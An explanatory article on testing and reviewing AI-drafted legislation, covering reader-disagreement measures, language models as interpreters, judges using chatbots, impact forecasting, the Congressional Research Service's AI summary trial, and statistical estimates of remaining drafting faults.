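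Lawmakers have good reasons to be vague. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) mentions two: broad wording can adapt to circumstances nobody foresaw, and it can win votes because each side hopes for its own reading. The second reason may be weaker than politicians think. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) estimated the ambiguity of proposals in online consultations in Taiwan and Austria and found that the more ambiguous ones did not attract more support across opposing groups, though bargaining among legislators may work differently. Vagueness can also be unlawful. In 1971 the US Supreme Court struck down a Cincinnati ordinance against "annoying" gatherings because people couldn't tell what it prohibited.

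It is hard to tell whether vagueness in an AI draft is deliberate or accidental. "Reasonable care" appears in many laws, so the model may have produced it as a stock phrase. The sponsor has to decide whether the council wants clerks and judges to work out what customers must do.

A drafter can't remove all of this uncertainty, only move it to cases that are rare or matter less. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why some uncertainty remains, using a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but it may or may not cover a child's electric toy car. Hart called this feature of general words their "open texture". Lawmakers also can't foresee every case, and until the toy car turns up they haven't decided how much quiet they would give up for children's play. Defining "vehicle" as anything with wheels and a motor settles the toy car but raises the question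 of electric wheelchairs.

### Measuring disagreement

The test has four steps:

1. Write cases near the edge of the rule, plus a few easy ones to check that readers understand the task.
2. Choose readers who resemble the people who will use the law, such as a clerk, a tenant, a landlord and a lawyer.
3. Have each reader decide every case alone, using only the text.
4. Calculate the disagreement on each case, then read the reasons behind the largest splits.

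Dong and colleagues provide a suitable measure. If $p$ is the share of readers who answer yes, the disagreement on a case is

$$d = 4p(1-p)$$

Two answers drawn at random from the pool conflict with probability $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of readers who gave one of the two possible answers. This probability is at most one half, so doubling it gives a scale from 0, when everyone agrees, to 1, when readers split evenly. The score for the whole provision is the average over all cases.

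Suppose five readers decide whether each of these customers failed to take reasonable care. The cases and answers are invented.

| Case | Readers who say yes | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Thieves cut a working lock | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Customer took the meter out, relocked the box and left the meter on the pavement | 5 | 0 |
| 3. Customer left a working lock open for one night | 3 | 0.96 |
| 4. Customer left a working lock open for a year | 4 | 0.64 |
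| 5. Lock broke a month ago and customer did nothing | 3 | 0.96 |
| 6. Box came without a lock | 1 | 0.64 |
| 7. Box came without a lock, and neighbours had warned of thefts | 2 | 0.96 |
| 8. Customer locked the box and went abroad for three months | 0 | 0 |
| 9. Landlord has the only key and left the box open | 1 | 0.64 |
| 10. Customer was too frail to close a stiff lock | 2 | 0.96 |
| **Average** | | **0.58** |

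The average has no meaning by itself, because adding ten more customers with locked boxes would halve it to 0.29 even if the ordinance stayed the same. As Dong and colleagues stress, drafters can only use the score to compare different wordings on the same cases with the same readers. The individual rows are more useful to the drafter. Most of the disagreement here is about locks, so the council should decide who has to supply and repair them.

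A test with five readers can also miss an interpretation entirely. If one competent reader in ten would adopt it, the chance that none of the five does is $0.9^5$, or 59%. With twenty readers, the chance is still 12%.

Dong and colleagues use a variation that helps to identify gaps. They ask each reader whether the text permits something and whether it prohibits it, and they count a reader who answers no to both as half a yes. For example, all five readers might answer no to both questions when asked about the Department billing a careless customer after replacing the meter. Then $p$ is 0.5 and the disagreement score is 1, although the readers gave identical answers. Answering no to both questions suggests that the text has a gap, while confident answers on opposite sides suggest that it is ambiguous.

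### Language models as test readers

Models could decide hundreds of cases for less than the cost of one panel of people, but a model may give different answers to the same question. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three models on 500 US appeals court cases in which one judge had dissented. Each model was asked 20 times which party should win, with identical text and settings chosen to minimize variation. Claude 3.5's answer changed at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o's on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5's on 50.4%.

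When a single model gives conflicting answers to a question, that is only weak evidence that the law is unclear. A legal expert who read pairs of conflicting answers found none of the analyses unsound. The models had weighed the arguments differently, which is consistent with unclear law. But if unclear law were the main cause, the models should have been unstable on the same questions, and mostly they were not. All three were unstable on only 24 questions, when chance alone would have produced about 12.

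A model's judgement can also depend on how the question is phrased. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) put 138 insurance disputes to 15 models in nine ways, for example by reversing "yes or no" or asking whether the customer was *not* covered. Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same judgement for all nine phrasings. Most of the models were small or had little training beyond the first stage, and some of the questions contained double negatives that confuse people as well. GPT-4, the most capable model, gave the same judgement for at least seven of the nine phrasings in 125 of the 138 disputes.

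The researchers also had survey answers from more than 1,300 people on the same disputes. With the best phrasing, and a cut-off chosen after seeing the survey results, GPT-4 matched the majority 83% of the time. Always answering "covered" would have matched it 61% of the time. In one dispute, a sculptor's bath cracked and leaked paint through the floor, and the policy covered an escape of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people did.

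*The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) is more optimistic and studies judgements much closer to those in section 4. It repeated three published experiments on lay judgement with models in place of people. Both people and models based their judgements of negligence more on whether someone did what others normally do than on costs and benefits. However, the models were better at identifying which facts matter than at estimating how much they matter. A model might therefore correctly predict that readers will ask whether the neighbours lock their boxes, but not how many readers would call an unlocked box careless.

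Models are more useful when they decide cases than when they rate a text for clarity. Dong and colleagues had a model play 30 people with different interests in university speech rules, such as an administrator and a student activist. The resulting disagreement scores had a moderate correlation (0.48) with scores from human panels. Asking a model directly how ambiguous each rule was worked much worse. On a set of policies designed to sound clearer or vaguer than they were, the direct ratings ranked the policies in nearly the reverse of the correct order.

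For the same reason, a long list of vague words is not necessarily a good one. In *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026), a model flagged 312 problems, such as vague terms and contradictory clauses, in 20 Greek laws, while a simple pattern search flagged 214. Somebody has to apply the flagged wording to cases to find out which problems matter. Ratings can work, though, if someone designs the criteria for a narrow field. Dong and colleagues cite a study by Hall and Paschal in which a model's clarity scores for prediction-market contracts predicted fairly well which ones people would later dispute.

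### When models agree

Agreement among models is even harder to interpret than disagreement. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 models graded the same answers from a mock Thai bar exam. The grading rules didn't cover answers that reached the correct conclusion but left out the decisive section of the law. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave 1 or 2. Both readings were coherent. Of the 26 models, 22 scored in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the third examiner's reading. The study was small, with three examiners and one disputed question, but an office that had tested those rules only on models would have concluded that they were fairly clear.

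One explanation is that models learn from much the same text. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that their three models agreed with each other on 70% to 79% of answers but with the courts on only 46% to 54%. They suggest similar training as a cause, though their summaries of the cases may also have favoured one side. Outside law, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, cautions that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one expects. Some questions are hard enough that independent readers would also get them wrong together.

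A drafter doesn't need to settle that argument. If models disagree about a case, a person should look at the wording. If the models all agree, the case still has to go to human readers, preferably including someone who would lose under the models' reading.

### Repairing the wording

He and colleagues automated both testing the text and repairing it. They took 56 principles that Anthropic had written for its Claude models and asked five other models whether real chatbot answers complied. For 20 of the principles, at least one model dissented on more than half of the answers. They then picked five principles that gave different results under different methods of legal interpretation and had a model rewrite them, which cut the disagreement to almost nothing with small edits.

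Some edits also changed the rule. One principle required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, but the edited version only forbade promoting or condoning them. An answer that never mentions torture might fail the first version but clearly passes the second. Most of the human reviewers did not consider this a substantial change, but a legislature might.

The same thing can happen to section 4. Suppose the drafter replaces "failed to take reasonable care of the meter" with "left a working lock on the meter box open". The five readers agree on every case except the tenth, where they split three to two over whether a stiff lock is "working". The average score falls from 0.58 to 0.10. But the customer who left the meter on the pavement now gets a free meter, and customers are better off if their lock is broken. The drafter should therefore compare the answers as well as the scores,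 and search the new wording for loopholes.

### Judges who consult chatbots

Many US judges start from a law's ordinary meaning, the way members of the public would understand the words. In 2024 Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, proposed only that courts "consider" whether language models "might" help them find that meaning. His separate opinion in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* is reproduced in EDRM's *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case* (2024). The case concerned a landscaper who had installed a trampoline in the ground, with a retaining wall and a wooden surround, and the parties argued over whether this was "landscaping" under his insurance policy. Colorado Lawyer (2026) explains that the court decided the case on another ground, which was that the landscaper had said in applying for the policy that he did not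 build playground equipment.

Newsom's main argument was that models learn from writing as varied as novels and comment threads, so they can predict how ordinary people use words. In a second case that year, he asked models the same question about the phrase "physically restrained" several times to see how much the answers varied. According to Greenberg Traurig's *‘Sequel’ Concurrence on AI Use in Legal Interpretation* (2024), he still saw models as an addition to the usual tools, not a replacement.

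Purushothama and colleagues object that a model probably repeats what people have written about words, for example in dictionaries, rather than providing evidence of how people use them. They also warn of "prompt shopping", where a party rephrases the question until the model gives the answer that party wants. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) add in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that a model tends to present one meaning where several are legitimate. The power to choose that meaning then passes from judges, who answer to the public, to the companies that build the models.

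Defenders reply that interpretation by lawyers and judges is not very objective either. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) asks whether lawyers interpret texts or "only project their own priors onto the page", and notes that many people doubt the reasons judges give. The criticism of judges is fair, but a losing party can appeal against a judge's reasoning. Prompt shopping seems easier to limit, because a court could require both sides to agree on the questions and publish every answer.

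The stakes are lower for a drafter than for a judge, who needs the right meaning. A drafter only needs to know that readers might differ, and can still change the words. If judges start to consult models, drafters will have another reason to test their text on models, because the models' interpretation may influence the ruling.

### Whose intention?

When wording is unclear, courts often ask what the legislature intended, as the Supreme Court did in *King v. Burwell*. No person chose most of the words in the Porto Alegre ordinance. In *The Death of the Legal Author*, Rabanos and Spaić (2026) ask whether such a text can be law, since many legal philosophers treat law as something an author makes on purpose.

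They conclude that it can, partly on the basis of an argument by the philosopher Francesca Poggi. She holds that the only intention members of a legislature clearly share is to approve a text through a procedure. The members need not agree on what the text means. On this account, the intention lies in the vote, so it matters little whether a lawyer, a lobbyist or a chatbot drafted the bill.

Rabanos and Spaić imagine a tribe that finds a book of rules, adopts it at a meeting and lives by it. Someone later discovers that cats produced the text by jumping on typewriters, and that a person collected whatever looked sensible. The tribe still seems to have law, because it adopted the rules and continues to use them to settle disputes.

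Philosophers such as Joseph Raz give intention a larger role. Raz argued that people interpreting deliberately made law should look for what its makers intended. Rabanos and Spaić concede that there is less intention to find in an AI draft. Someone who prompts a chatbot for a bill intends to make a law and change how people behave, but no intention lies behind the particular words.

The vote makes the ordinance binding, but it doesn't help a judge decide what "reasonable care" requires. With a human draft, the judge can sometimes consult the drafter's instructions or notes. Courts also tend to presume that a change of wording within a law signals a change of meaning, which makes sense only if the author chose words carefully. Explanatory documents may not help either. ChatGPT wrote both the text of the Porto Alegre ordinance and its justification, so a judge who consulted the justification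 to find the council's purpose would partly be reading the model's guess.

A council can itself supply some of the missing intention. Before the vote, the members could decide the ten cases in the table and put the answers into the ordinance as examples. A judge would then know that the council had considered the case of a customer with a broken lock, and what it had decided.

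## Estimating what a law will do once in force

Even if every reader interprets the sample ordinance the same way, nobody can work out its cost from the words alone, because the cost depends on how many meters thieves take, how many customers report the theft and how quickly the Department sends an installer. A forecast therefore needs evidence about how people will behave, how officials will apply the law, and about circumstances such as the price of scrap metal. Some of that evidence won't exist until the law has been in force for a while.

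### Four tools and how to check them

An impact assessment sets out the problem, the alternatives and their expected costs and benefits before anyone decides. At that stage a reviewer can check only its data and reasoning.

Microsimulation applies a rule to each household in a representative survey and adds up the results:

$$T = \sum_i w_i \, f(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ stands for the facts about household $i$, $f$ computes its tax or benefit, and $w_i$ is the number of real households it represents. If a surveyed household would gain 300 a year and represents 2,000 households, it adds 600,000 to the estimated annual cost. A reviewer can run the model on the law already in force and compare the total with what the government actually paid. This tests the survey and the calculation, but not the prediction of how people will react to a new rule. According to *Modelling Distributional Impacts of Carbon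 Taxation* (2026), models of carbon taxes only sometimes include such reactions. Even a model that does may account for families driving less when petrol costs more, but not for families selling their car.

A pilot measures real behaviour by trying the rule on a small group first, but small pilots give noisy results. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, 2026) treated a fifth of a vaccination trial in Ghana as a pilot, with ten or eleven villages in each group. In the pilot villages, the larger of two cash payments seemed to lower vaccination by 6.9 percentage points. In the 60% of the trial they had held back, the same payment raised it by 11.2 points, though that figure is uncertain too. Vaccination rates varied so much between villages that chance differences outweighed the effect of the money.

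The last tool is a review after the law has taken effect. Many UK regulations must have one by their fifth anniversary. In May 2026, 47 of these reviews were overdue, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026). The committee, which examines the evidence behind UK regulations, had counted more than 80 overdue reviews a year earlier.

### How accurate past estimates have been

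*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared agencies' cost predictions for 28 rules with later studies of the actual costs. The agencies overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only 3. The test for accuracy was fairly generous. In the study's 1999 draft, which covered 25 rules, a prediction counted as accurate if the actual cost fell within 25% of it or within its own error bounds.

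The two US agencies responsible for most of the rules overestimated the cost per unit of pollution or risk removed about as often as they underestimated it. They overestimated total costs largely because the rules removed less pollution or risk than expected. Suppose an agency expects 100 factories to spend $200,000 each, or $20 million in all. If half of them ignore the rule, it costs $10 million, but the public gets only about half the benefit. A reviewer who finds that a law cost less than predicted should therefore check how many people obeyed it.

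Innovation also lowered costs. When US officials estimated the cost of phasing out refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, nobody could yet produce one of the main substitutes commercially. By the early 1990s, most new American cars with air conditioning used that substitute.

The 28 rules are not a random sample, because the researchers could include only rules that someone had later studied. In the draft, which covered 25 rules, 8 used economic incentives such as tradable pollution permits, and agencies had overestimated the costs of 7 of those 8. Few rules use such incentives, so agencies may estimate the costs of ordinary rules more accurately.

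Budget offices check themselves more regularly. The Congressional Budget Office (2026), which makes forecasts for the US Congress, compared its June 2024 projections for fiscal year 2025 with the results:

| | Error for 2025 | Average error in earlier years |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 6% too low | 6% |
| Customs duties | 61% too low | 9% |
| Total spending | 2% too low | 3% |

The office misjudged customs duties because it assumes that current policy will continue, and the administration raised tariffs in 2025. Its errors are much larger in some years. The Congressional Budget Office (2024) told Congress that it had underestimated the 2023 deficit by 3.9% of GDP, compared with an average error of around 1%.

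These errors are for the whole budget, so they are weak evidence of how accurate the estimates for single laws are. The office adds the expected effect of each new law to its projection. If it expected a law to raise $10 billion and the law raised $5 billion, nobody could detect that mistake in a revenue total that was off by $334 billion. Measuring the effect of one law requires comparing the people or places it covered with similar ones it did not.

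### Rating an assessment before anyone knows the outcome

The Regulatory Policy Committee (2026) rates UK impact assessments green (fit for purpose) or red (not fit), and judges the evidence rather than the policy. It asks whether the department has explained the problem and why government must act, considered a range of alternatives, and supported its preferred option with evidence. An assessment that fails any of these tests will probably get a red rating. Departments often fail to explore the option of doing nothing.

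The Regulatory Policy Committee had rated 122 assessments under the current system by June 2026, according to its *How the quality of regulatory assessments compares across departments* (2026). Only 70% were green when departments first submitted them. Most of the others improved after the committee sent back its concerns, and 6 of the 122 ended up red. The housing ministry did worst, with 60% of its first submissions unfit. In February 2026 the committee gave a red rating to the ministry's assessments of energy standards for new buildings. A day later, the committee's opinion on the Decent Homes Standard gave the same rating to the ministry's assessment of quality standards for rented homes.

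A green rating doesn't mean that the forecast is right. These figures don't include an error rate for the committee's ratings. Calculating one would require comparing the ratings with what the laws later did, which the overdue reviews make harder. The committee also grades each department's plan for monitoring the law, and found about 16% of the plans weak or very weak. This grade doesn't affect the colour, so a department can get a green rating without an adequate plan for checking its forecast.

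### When a model writes the official case

Within seconds, a language model can produce a document that looks like an impact assessment. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, tested a similar task. They gave six models the changes in 15 Romanian bills and asked each model five times per bill for the most likely explanatory memorandum, which gives the official reasons for a bill. Another language model then scored the 450 answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the real memoranda.

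Three models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 4.6 for overall closeness, while three versions of Meta's Llama averaged 3.8 to 4.0. The top three scored lower on factual accuracy, at 4.1 to 4.4. Claude Haiku 4.5 tied for first on closeness but scored lowest of the three on factual accuracy, and its errors included invented article numbers and wrong dates.

The scores are probably too high. The grader never gave a score below 3 and tended to give longer answers higher marks (a correlation of 0.56), and the top models wrote about twice as much as the others. Even a perfect grader would not have measured how well the models predict a law's effects, because it would have compared their answers with the bill's memorandum, which the sponsors write to justify the bill before anyone knows its effects. If a memorandum predicts 5,000 new jobs and the law creates none, a model that also predicts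 5,000 gets full marks.

The models came closest on bills that carry out EU directives or change procedures, where the reasons follow a familiar template. They did worst on bills with particular local motives, such as one that set aside money for a single religious institution. For these bills, they gave plausible general reasons. A council that asks a model to justify an ordinance may get the usual reasons for such laws instead of the council's own.

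### Forecasts and simulated populations

A better test compares a model's predictions with real outcomes. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans of economic studies and asked them to predict results published after their knowledge cutoffs. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for always predicting the average effect from the other papers. A standard deviation measures how much an outcome varies between people. If monthly water bills have a standard deviation of $20, an error of 0.053 standard deviations is about $1.

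For each answer, the models also gave a range meant to contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained the result 75% to 83% of the time. A reviewer can therefore ask for the range and look hardest at the predictions where it is wide.

This is the most encouraging evidence for AI forecasts of policy, but the effects of laws are harder to predict than the results of most of these studies. Nearly all the studies were randomised trials with detailed public plans, and the models tended to do better when the plan was longer. A trial's organisers make sure participants get the treatment, but the officials who carry out a law may be slow or short of money.

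Another approach is to have a model play hundreds of individual people and count what they do. Batistoni and colleagues tried this on the Ghanaian trial and on a Swedish one, where a 200-kronor payment raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. Four models trained on related studies predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points for the payment. Training on the pilot instead brought the predicted vaccination rates close to the real ones, but the predicted effects mostly reproduced the pilot's errors. Overall, the predicted effects were no more reliable than a forecast of no effect.

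People simulated by an LLM can give realistic answers and still react to a policy differently from real people. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated 59,508 real participants from 62 countries in an experiment on climate messages. The simulated answers were about as close to the real ones as those from a simple regression, but the errors in the estimated effects of the messages were about twice as large (around 9 points out of 100, compared with 4.4 for the regression). When the researchers chose the prompt that gave the most realistic answers, the estimated effects became less accurate in eight of nine cases.

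One reason is that simulated people act on their beliefs more consistently than real people do. The correlation between believing in climate change and acting on it was 0.11 in the human data and 0.39 in one model's data. A simulation like that could make an information campaign look far more effective than it would be.

Both studies used older or smaller models than GPT-6 Astra, so current ones may simulate people better. Adding more detail about each person may not help, since *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) reports that better predictions for individuals did not reliably improve the total for the population. Data on how people actually behaved help more, but nobody has them yet for a new law. In *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026), adjusting a simulation to such data cut its error from 78 to 26. With the same adjustment, simulating one person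 instead of ten gave an error of 32, so most of the accuracy came from the data.

*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues, as a matter of principle, that nobody should simulate a population without its participation, or without someone being accountable for the result. This is easy to respect for a city ordinance, because the council can ask some of its water customers directly.

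### What the ordinance would cost

Suppose customers report 1,000 stolen meters a year, a replacement costs the city 50, and the Department misses the deadline for 10% of them. Suppose also that the regulator has approved the waiver, that it starts when the deadline passes, and that late replacements arrive 15 days late on average. At 2 a day, each late one costs the city 30 in lost water charges. If $N$ is the number of reports and $\ell$ the share that are late, the yearly cost is

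$$C = N\,(50 + 30\,\ell)$$

which comes to 53,000. This ignores customers who lose their claim through carelessness, and those who block the installer to get free water.

The calculation holds the number of reports fixed, but the ordinance gives people a reason to report. Some customers who used to go without a meter will now ask for one, and a few may sell theirs and report a theft. The second column below shows the results if reports rise by half. The third shows the results if the Department also has only enough installers to replace 900 meters on time.

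| | Reports unchanged | Reports up by half | Reports up by half, no extra installers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Late replacements | 100 | 150 | 600 |
| Cost of meters | 50,000 | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Lost water charges | 3,000 | 4,500 | 18,000 |
| **Total** | **53,000** | **79,500** | **93,000** |

If a meter costs 55 instead of 50, the first total rises by only 5,000. The assumption about reports adds 26,500, and the reviewer can't tell from the ordinance whether it is right. A model that left it out could produce an estimate of 53,000 without making any arithmetic errors.

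The council could test the assumption by offering free replacements in one district for six months. If the district normally has 50 reports in that time, a rise of half would bring the total to 75. If thefts were independent, the total would rarely exceed about 64 by chance. But thieves may well clear a whole street in one night, which would make the real variation larger, as it was between the Ghanaian villages. The council should compare the district with the rest of the city over the same months, and should not expect a pilot this small to detect a rise of 10%.

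### What a reviewer can verify before the vote

No reviewer can confirm the 79,500 in advance, but four things are open to checking:

1. Recalculate every total, preferably with a program, and change one input at a time to see which ones matter.
2. Trace each number to its source, as with any citation. The 1,000 thefts, for example, should match the Department's records.
3. List the assumptions about behaviour and enforcement, including those the estimate leaves unstated, such as a fixed number of reports. Each needs either evidence or a range.
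4. Find the commitment to measure the results, with a date, a named official and the figures that official will collect.

The fourth has to start before the ordinance takes effect, because if the Department only begins counting reports then, nobody will be able to tell whether they rose. The council should collect a year of earlier figures and record its forecast of 79,500 with them. It should also choose the measures now, as the United Arab Emirates plans to do for its laws, because if the Department chooses them afterwards, it can pick the ones that make it look good.

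## Deciding who checks what, and when to stop

A small council may have one lawyer and a few days for all these checks, so it should start with cheap ones that can end the review. Suppose that looking up the enabling law takes 10 minutes and sinks one draft in ten, while a loophole search takes 20 hours and sinks three in ten. If the reviewer stops at the first fatal fault, and the two kinds of fault are independent, starting with the lookup takes 10 + 0.9 × 1,200 = 1,090 minutes on average. Starting with the loophole search takes 1,200 + 0.7 × 10 = 1,207. The general rule is to do the checks in order of

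$$\frac{c}{p}$$

from lowest to highest, where $c$ is the time a check takes and $p$ the probability that it ends the review. The lookup scores 100 and the loophole search 4,000. For most drafts, this gives an order something like this:

| Step | Who does it | Send the draft back if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the draft with the prompt | Clerk and sponsor | The sponsor doesn't want a provision or can't explain it |
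| 2. Look up the enabling law and other citations | Program, then clerk | The enabling provision doesn't exist |
| 3. Check definitions, cross-references and amending instructions | Program, then editor | The amendments don't fit the current law |
| 4. Read the cited passages and look for conflicts | Lawyer | A higher law forbids the rule or gives no power to make it |
| 5. Run test cases | Programmer and lawyer | A result depends on a choice the sponsor hasn't made |
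| 6. Look for loopholes and test readers' interpretations | Second lawyer, people affected, AI | Someone can easily defeat the law's purpose |
| 7. Check the cost estimate | Budget analyst | An assumption that drives the total has no evidence |
| 8. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on the final text | Program and lawyer | A correction has created a new fault |

The sample ordinance would go back at step 2, because article 61 doesn't exist. If no other article gives the council power over meters, nobody needs to spend days on the waiver.

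The person who signs can't repeat all eight steps, but they should at least read the final text in full, open the enabling provision in the official source, and see a record of the review. A note that "legal has checked this" is too vague. A useful entry for step 4 would read, "City attorney, version of 3 March, compared with all 48 articles of the Act. Waiver conflicts with article 30. Sponsor will ask the regulator for approval." The version matters because a check of one draft proves little about a later one.

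### The Congressional Research Service's trial

Someone who has to sign a 200-page bill may prefer to read a summary, which a language model can write in seconds. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which does nonpartisan research for Congress, has tested whether AI-written summaries are good enough to publish. Only twelve of its analysts write the official bill summaries, according to First Branch Forecast's *Mix and Match*, so thousands of bills have a late summary or none. According to its parent institution, the Library of Congress (2026), CRS published 5,407 summaries in fiscal year 2025, which works out to about 450 per analyst.

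The Congressional Research Service (CRS) ran about 1,000 bills through six AI products, and its staff reviewed the 3,000 resulting summaries. Its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee in June 2026 that fewer than 3% met the agency's standard. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) describes the lawmakers as "stunned".

To meet the standard, a summary had to be accurate, coherent, relevant and objective. A product that met each of these criteria 41% of the time, independently, would meet all four in fewer than 3% of its summaries. Donfried also explained that a summary has to cover how the bill would change the law. According to an archived Library of Congress page from 2009, analysts wrote an abstract of up to about 250 words when a member introduced a bill. Once a committee reported the bill or a chamber passed it, they wrote a fuller digest of its effect on programs and current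 law. If a bill reads only "strike 'thirty days' and insert 'sixty days'", nobody can write that digest without the law it amends. CRS hasn't published its method, so it's unclear whether the products were given that law.

The 3% figure is a poor guide to current models. Donfried's written testimony dates the tests to fiscal year 2024, which ended in September 2024, although FedScoop and Legis1 describe two years of testing. CRS also used free versions of the products. It plans to spend fiscal year 2027 comparing ChatGPT, Claude, Google AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot.

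An average over six products can also hide one that did much better than the others. Robert Newlen, the acting Librarian of Congress, described the results as "some models successful, some not", according to Legis1's *Library of Congress Budget Hearing Spotlights Cybersecurity Gaps, AI Ambitions* (2026). If each product wrote 500 summaries, 1% of the summaries from five products and 12% from the sixth could have passed, and the overall pass rate would still be under 3%.

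A pass rate on one task doesn't carry over to others. In Columbia Journalism Review's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism*, all but one of the models beat people at short summaries, but the models' long summaries were surprisingly poor. A pass rate also doesn't show how much time a draft would save, because a summary that needs one correction and a summary that invents a provision both count as failures.

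CRS responded by dividing the job into steps. "Maybe AI can't help us produce a bill summary out of the gate," Donfried told the Committee on House Administration. Her agency now plans seven uses of AI at different points in the work. One is to identify the bills about to reach the floor, so that analysts can summarise those first. A mistake there does little harm, because a bill the tool misses will soon appear on the floor schedule anyway. Newlen (2026) told appropriators in *Statement of Robert R. Newlen* that summaries are still the Library's top priority for AI. But CRS would train a model on legislative data only if Congress funds it, and the increase in summaries is still a forecast.

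A drafting office can divide a review in the same way. Finding every "shall" in a long bill is a good step to give to AI by Ascher's test of how much effort verification takes. Deciding whether article 30 covers the waiver isn't, because a lawyer would have to redo the legal analysis to verify the answer.

### AI as a reviewer

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired on page 300, and an office can run it ten times for a few dollars, each time from the viewpoint of a different person the law affects. The citation checkers described earlier found typing errors that human authors had missed. So AI is useful for finding additional faults, but it is much riskier to let it decide what people don't need to read.

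The risk is greatest when the same model wrote the draft. A model that learned an outdated version of the State Water Services Act may cite article 61, and a second copy will miss the error because it learned the same version. Giving the reviewing copy the official text fixes that problem but helps less with omissions. If a model overlooked shops when it wrote "dwelling", a copy may well overlook them when it reviews the draft. A model from another company is only somewhat better, since the models in the Colombian test often picked the same wrong answer.

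People, even experienced lawyers, also accept fluent AI text too easily. The lawyer in *Farris* filed false quotations after hours of work on an AI draft, and the Polish exam jury at first thought the AI judgments looked valid. These cases show that this happens, but not how often. FedScoop reports that Representative Julie Johnson, after hearing CRS's results, warned policymakers against "a false sense of security" about AI's accuracy.

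When an AI reviewer reports no faults, the lawyer can come to trust the draft too much. The lawyer should therefore finish their own list of faults before opening the AI's. This takes no extra time, and the office needs separate lists anyway to estimate how many faults are left.

### Measuring a reviewer with planted errors

An office can test its human reviewers the way it would test a citation checker, by planting errors in a test copy of a bill. Someone outside the review plants the errors and keeps a list of them. The reviewers know that the office runs such tests, but not which bills contain planted errors or how many. Afterwards the office counts the errors they found and the sound provisions they flagged. It must then destroy the test copy so that the planted errors don't end up in the bill put to a vote.

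Here is an invented result for one reviewer:

| Planted error | Planted | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong article or section number | 8 | 8 |
| Changed deadline or amount | 6 | 5 |
| Deleted exception or definition | 6 | 3 |
| **Total** | **20** | **16** |

The rates in the individual rows are more useful than the overall rate of 80%. The office can trust this reviewer with numbers, but the reviewer misses half the omissions, so the office should have someone else look for omissions or add a separate check for them. The overall rate is also imprecise, because with only 20 planted errors its 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%.

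The same test gives a rough count of the real faults. If the reviewer also found 12 real faults in the test copy, and catches real faults at the same 80% rate as planted ones, there are 12 / 0.8 = 15 in total. But planted errors are often easier to find than real ones, since the person planting them has to think of them first. If the reviewer catches only half of the real faults, the total is 24.

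### Estimating how many faults are left

Two reviewers who work separately can make an estimate without planting anything. Suppose one finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 8 of the first one's 12, or two thirds. If she finds two thirds of all the faults, her 10 are two thirds of the total, which is therefore 15:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{12 \times 10}{8} = 15$$

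Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of faults each reviewer found, and $m$ is the number they both found. Together they found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different faults, so about one is left. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If the reviewers had found 6 faults in common instead of 8, the estimate would have been 20, with 4 still to find.

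It also assumes that finding a fault doesn't depend on whether the other reviewer found it. In practice some faults are easy for everyone and others are hard for everyone. Suppose the draft really has 30 faults, and 15 of them are omissions that neither reviewer ever notices. The reviewers find 12 and 10 of the other 15, with 8 in common, and the formula gives 15 again. Half the faults have dropped out of the calculation. More generally, if the reviewers find shares $a$ and $b$ of the faults, the estimate is roughly

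$$\hat{N} \approx N \cdot \frac{ab}{ab + k}$$

where $N$ is the true number and $k$ is the share of faults that both find, minus the share $ab$ expected by chance. In this example $ab$ is 0.4 × 0.33, or about 0.13, so chance alone would put 4 of the 30 faults on both lists. The actual number is 8, which makes $k$ about 0.13 too and cuts the estimate in half.

Using two copies of one model makes this much worse. Suppose each copy finds 12 faults, and 11 of them are the same. The formula estimates 13.1 faults in total, and the copies have found 13 between them, so almost none seem to remain. But the overlap is high because the copies review the draft in the same way, and it would be just as high if both had missed another 17 faults. An office that wants an estimate should pair reviewers who are likely to miss different things, such as a lawyer and a model, and treat the result as a minimum.

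The formula works only if both reviewers look for the same kinds of fault. If a lawyer looks only for conflicts and a programmer only for wrong sums, they may find just 2 faults in common, and the formula will give an absurdly high estimate of 60.

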